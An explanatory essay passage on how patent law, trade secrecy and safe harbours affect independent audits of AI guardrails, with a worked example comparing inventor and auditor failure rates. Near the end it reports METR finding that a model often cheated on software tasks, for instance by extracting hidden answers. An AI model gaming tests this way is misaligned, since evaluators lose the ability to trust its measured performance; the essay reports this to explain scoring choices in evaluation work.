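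American courts once seemed likely to allow such tests. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for philosophical experiments, or to find out whether it worked as described, which is what an auditor does. But in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) the federal appeals court for patent cases read this exception very narrowly. John Madey, a physicist, had left Duke after a dispute, and the university kept using equipment covered by his patents. The court held that the exception protects only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry. It does not protect work that furthers an institution's legitimate business, even if the institution is a nonprofit, and a university's business includes research and teaching.

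An American auditor that copies a patented guardrail without permission probably cannot rely on the exception, because evaluation is its business. The damages might be small, since a test earns no sales, but defending a patent suit can cost millions of dollars, which is enough to discourage a small non-profit. Contractors doing official tests are protected if the federal government authorises them to use a patented invention on its behalf. The patent owner can then seek compensation from the government but cannot sue the contractor.

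Patent law in much of Europe allows more research on patented inventions. Britain, Germany and the agreement behind the EU's Unified Patent Court all allow experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention. In the 1990s Germany's highest civil court applied this exception to clinical trials with a commercial purpose, as long as they were designed to produce new knowledge about the patented drug. An auditor who copied a patented guardrail to learn when it fails would have a good argument that the exception applies.

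These exceptions generally cover research *on* an invention but not research *with* it, so an evaluator who used a patented testing tool to examine somebody else's model would probably need a licence. Belgian law covers both kinds of research.

Even research on the invention may not qualify in Britain if its purpose is to reassure someone. In *Monsanto v Stauffer* (1985), a case about field trials of a weedkiller, the Court of Appeal held that trials meant to discover something unknown count as experiments, but trials meant only to demonstrate to a customer or regulator that a product works as its maker claims do not. An audit that looks for unknown weaknesses resembles the protected trials, while a fixed set of checks for a certificate resembles the unprotected ones. Parliament later widened the exemption for medicines, but not for AI.

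In the United States, Congress has allowed companies to use a patented drug to produce data for the regulator without infringing the patent. A similar exemption for AI safety tests would let auditors copy a patented method, such as a guardrail, to study it but not sell it. The patent owner would lose very little, because a guardrail's value lies in protecting products.

Proposals to protect good-faith testers have usually addressed account suspensions and lawsuits over hacking or breaches of a website's terms, rather than patent suits. The paper that Altiorem summarises recommends a safe harbour for safety research, and the EU code of practice already contains one. Companies that sign the code promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators they give access to, if those evaluators follow certain rules. The companies also normally may not delay publication for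 more than 30 business days. The promise is broad enough to cover a patent suit by the company itself, but it cannot bind a university or rival that owns the patent. An auditor can address this by getting a short written licence from every known owner that allows the auditor to copy, modify and test the method and publish the results.

### Patents compared with secrecy

Patents also help auditors, because an applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. An auditor of a guardrail like Vodafone's can learn from the application that it screens prompts before they reach the model, and plan tests around that design. If the method were a trade secret, the auditor might know only that a filter existed.

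Anyone may read a published patent application, but they may need permission to implement the method once the patent is granted. A trade secret, by contrast, doesn't stop someone from working out the same method independently or by taking apart a lawfully bought product, unless a contract forbids it. In principle, this leaves outside testers freer than a patent does, but most large AI models run on the developer's own computers, so there is little to take apart, and the terms of use often prohibit trying.

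Secrecy also limits what auditors can publish more than patents do. The agreement between OpenAI and METR restricted confidential information, not the use of patents, and the laws in California and New York let developers remove trade secrets from their safety reports. A developer could hardly claim that what it had published in a patent application was still secret. So a safety researcher who has to choose between patenting a method and hiding it will often help outside scrutiny more by patenting it, despite the conflict of interest this creates. Publishing the method without a patent would be even better for auditors, if the researcher can afford to.

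Patent applications rarely include the trained model or its full training data, and the product may have changed since the filing. Companies can therefore patent the general method and keep secret the details that determine its performance. They can also defend secrecy on security grounds, because attackers can read patents too. But a guardrail that works only while its general design stays hidden is fragile, since attackers can learn a lot about it by watching what it blocks.

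### When the auditor and the inventor disagree

Suppose the inventor of a guardrail reports 4 failures in 400 trials, and an independent auditor finds 12 in 200. The failure rates are 1% and 6%, so the gap is 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.0175

or 1.75 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. This formula is rough when one side has only four failures. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small numbers, gives about 2.0 to 9.2. Either way, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

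The gap does not show that the inventor was biased. The auditor may have used harder tests, or set up the guardrail wrongly. To find out, the auditor should also run the inventor's 400 prompts. Two possible outcomes lead to very different conclusions:

| Auditor's result on the inventor's prompts | Part of the gap due to how each side ran or scored the tests | Part due to the choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|
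| 5 failures in 400 (1.25%) | 0.25 points | 4.75 points |
| 22 failures in 400 (5.5%) | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |

If the auditor finds 5 failures on the inventor's prompts, the inventor's figure was essentially right for those prompts, and the auditor's own prompts are harder. The inventor might have avoided hard prompts because of the patent or to measure performance in everyday use. A plan written before the study would help readers decide which reason is more likely.

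If the auditor finds 22 failures, the two sides are getting different results from the same prompts. They should first check that they used the same version and settings. Then they can ask someone who doesn't know which side ran each trial to rescore the answers to the 18 or more prompts on which they disagree.

The way a test is scored can greatly change its result, even when nobody has a patent. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both figures and said that neither was a robust measurement. If an inventor had published one figure and an auditor the other, they would have seemed to disagree seriously about the facts, when they disagreed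 only about what counts as success.

Once the auditor has run both sets of prompts, a buyer can weight the results by the attacks expected in the intended use. In the first outcome, the guardrail fails on 1.25% of the inventor's prompts and 6% of the auditor's. A buyer who expects one attack in ten to resemble the auditor's should plan for a failure rate of about 1.7%. If the buyer expects half of the attacks to resemble the auditor's, the rate rises to about 3.6%, more than three times what the inventor reported.
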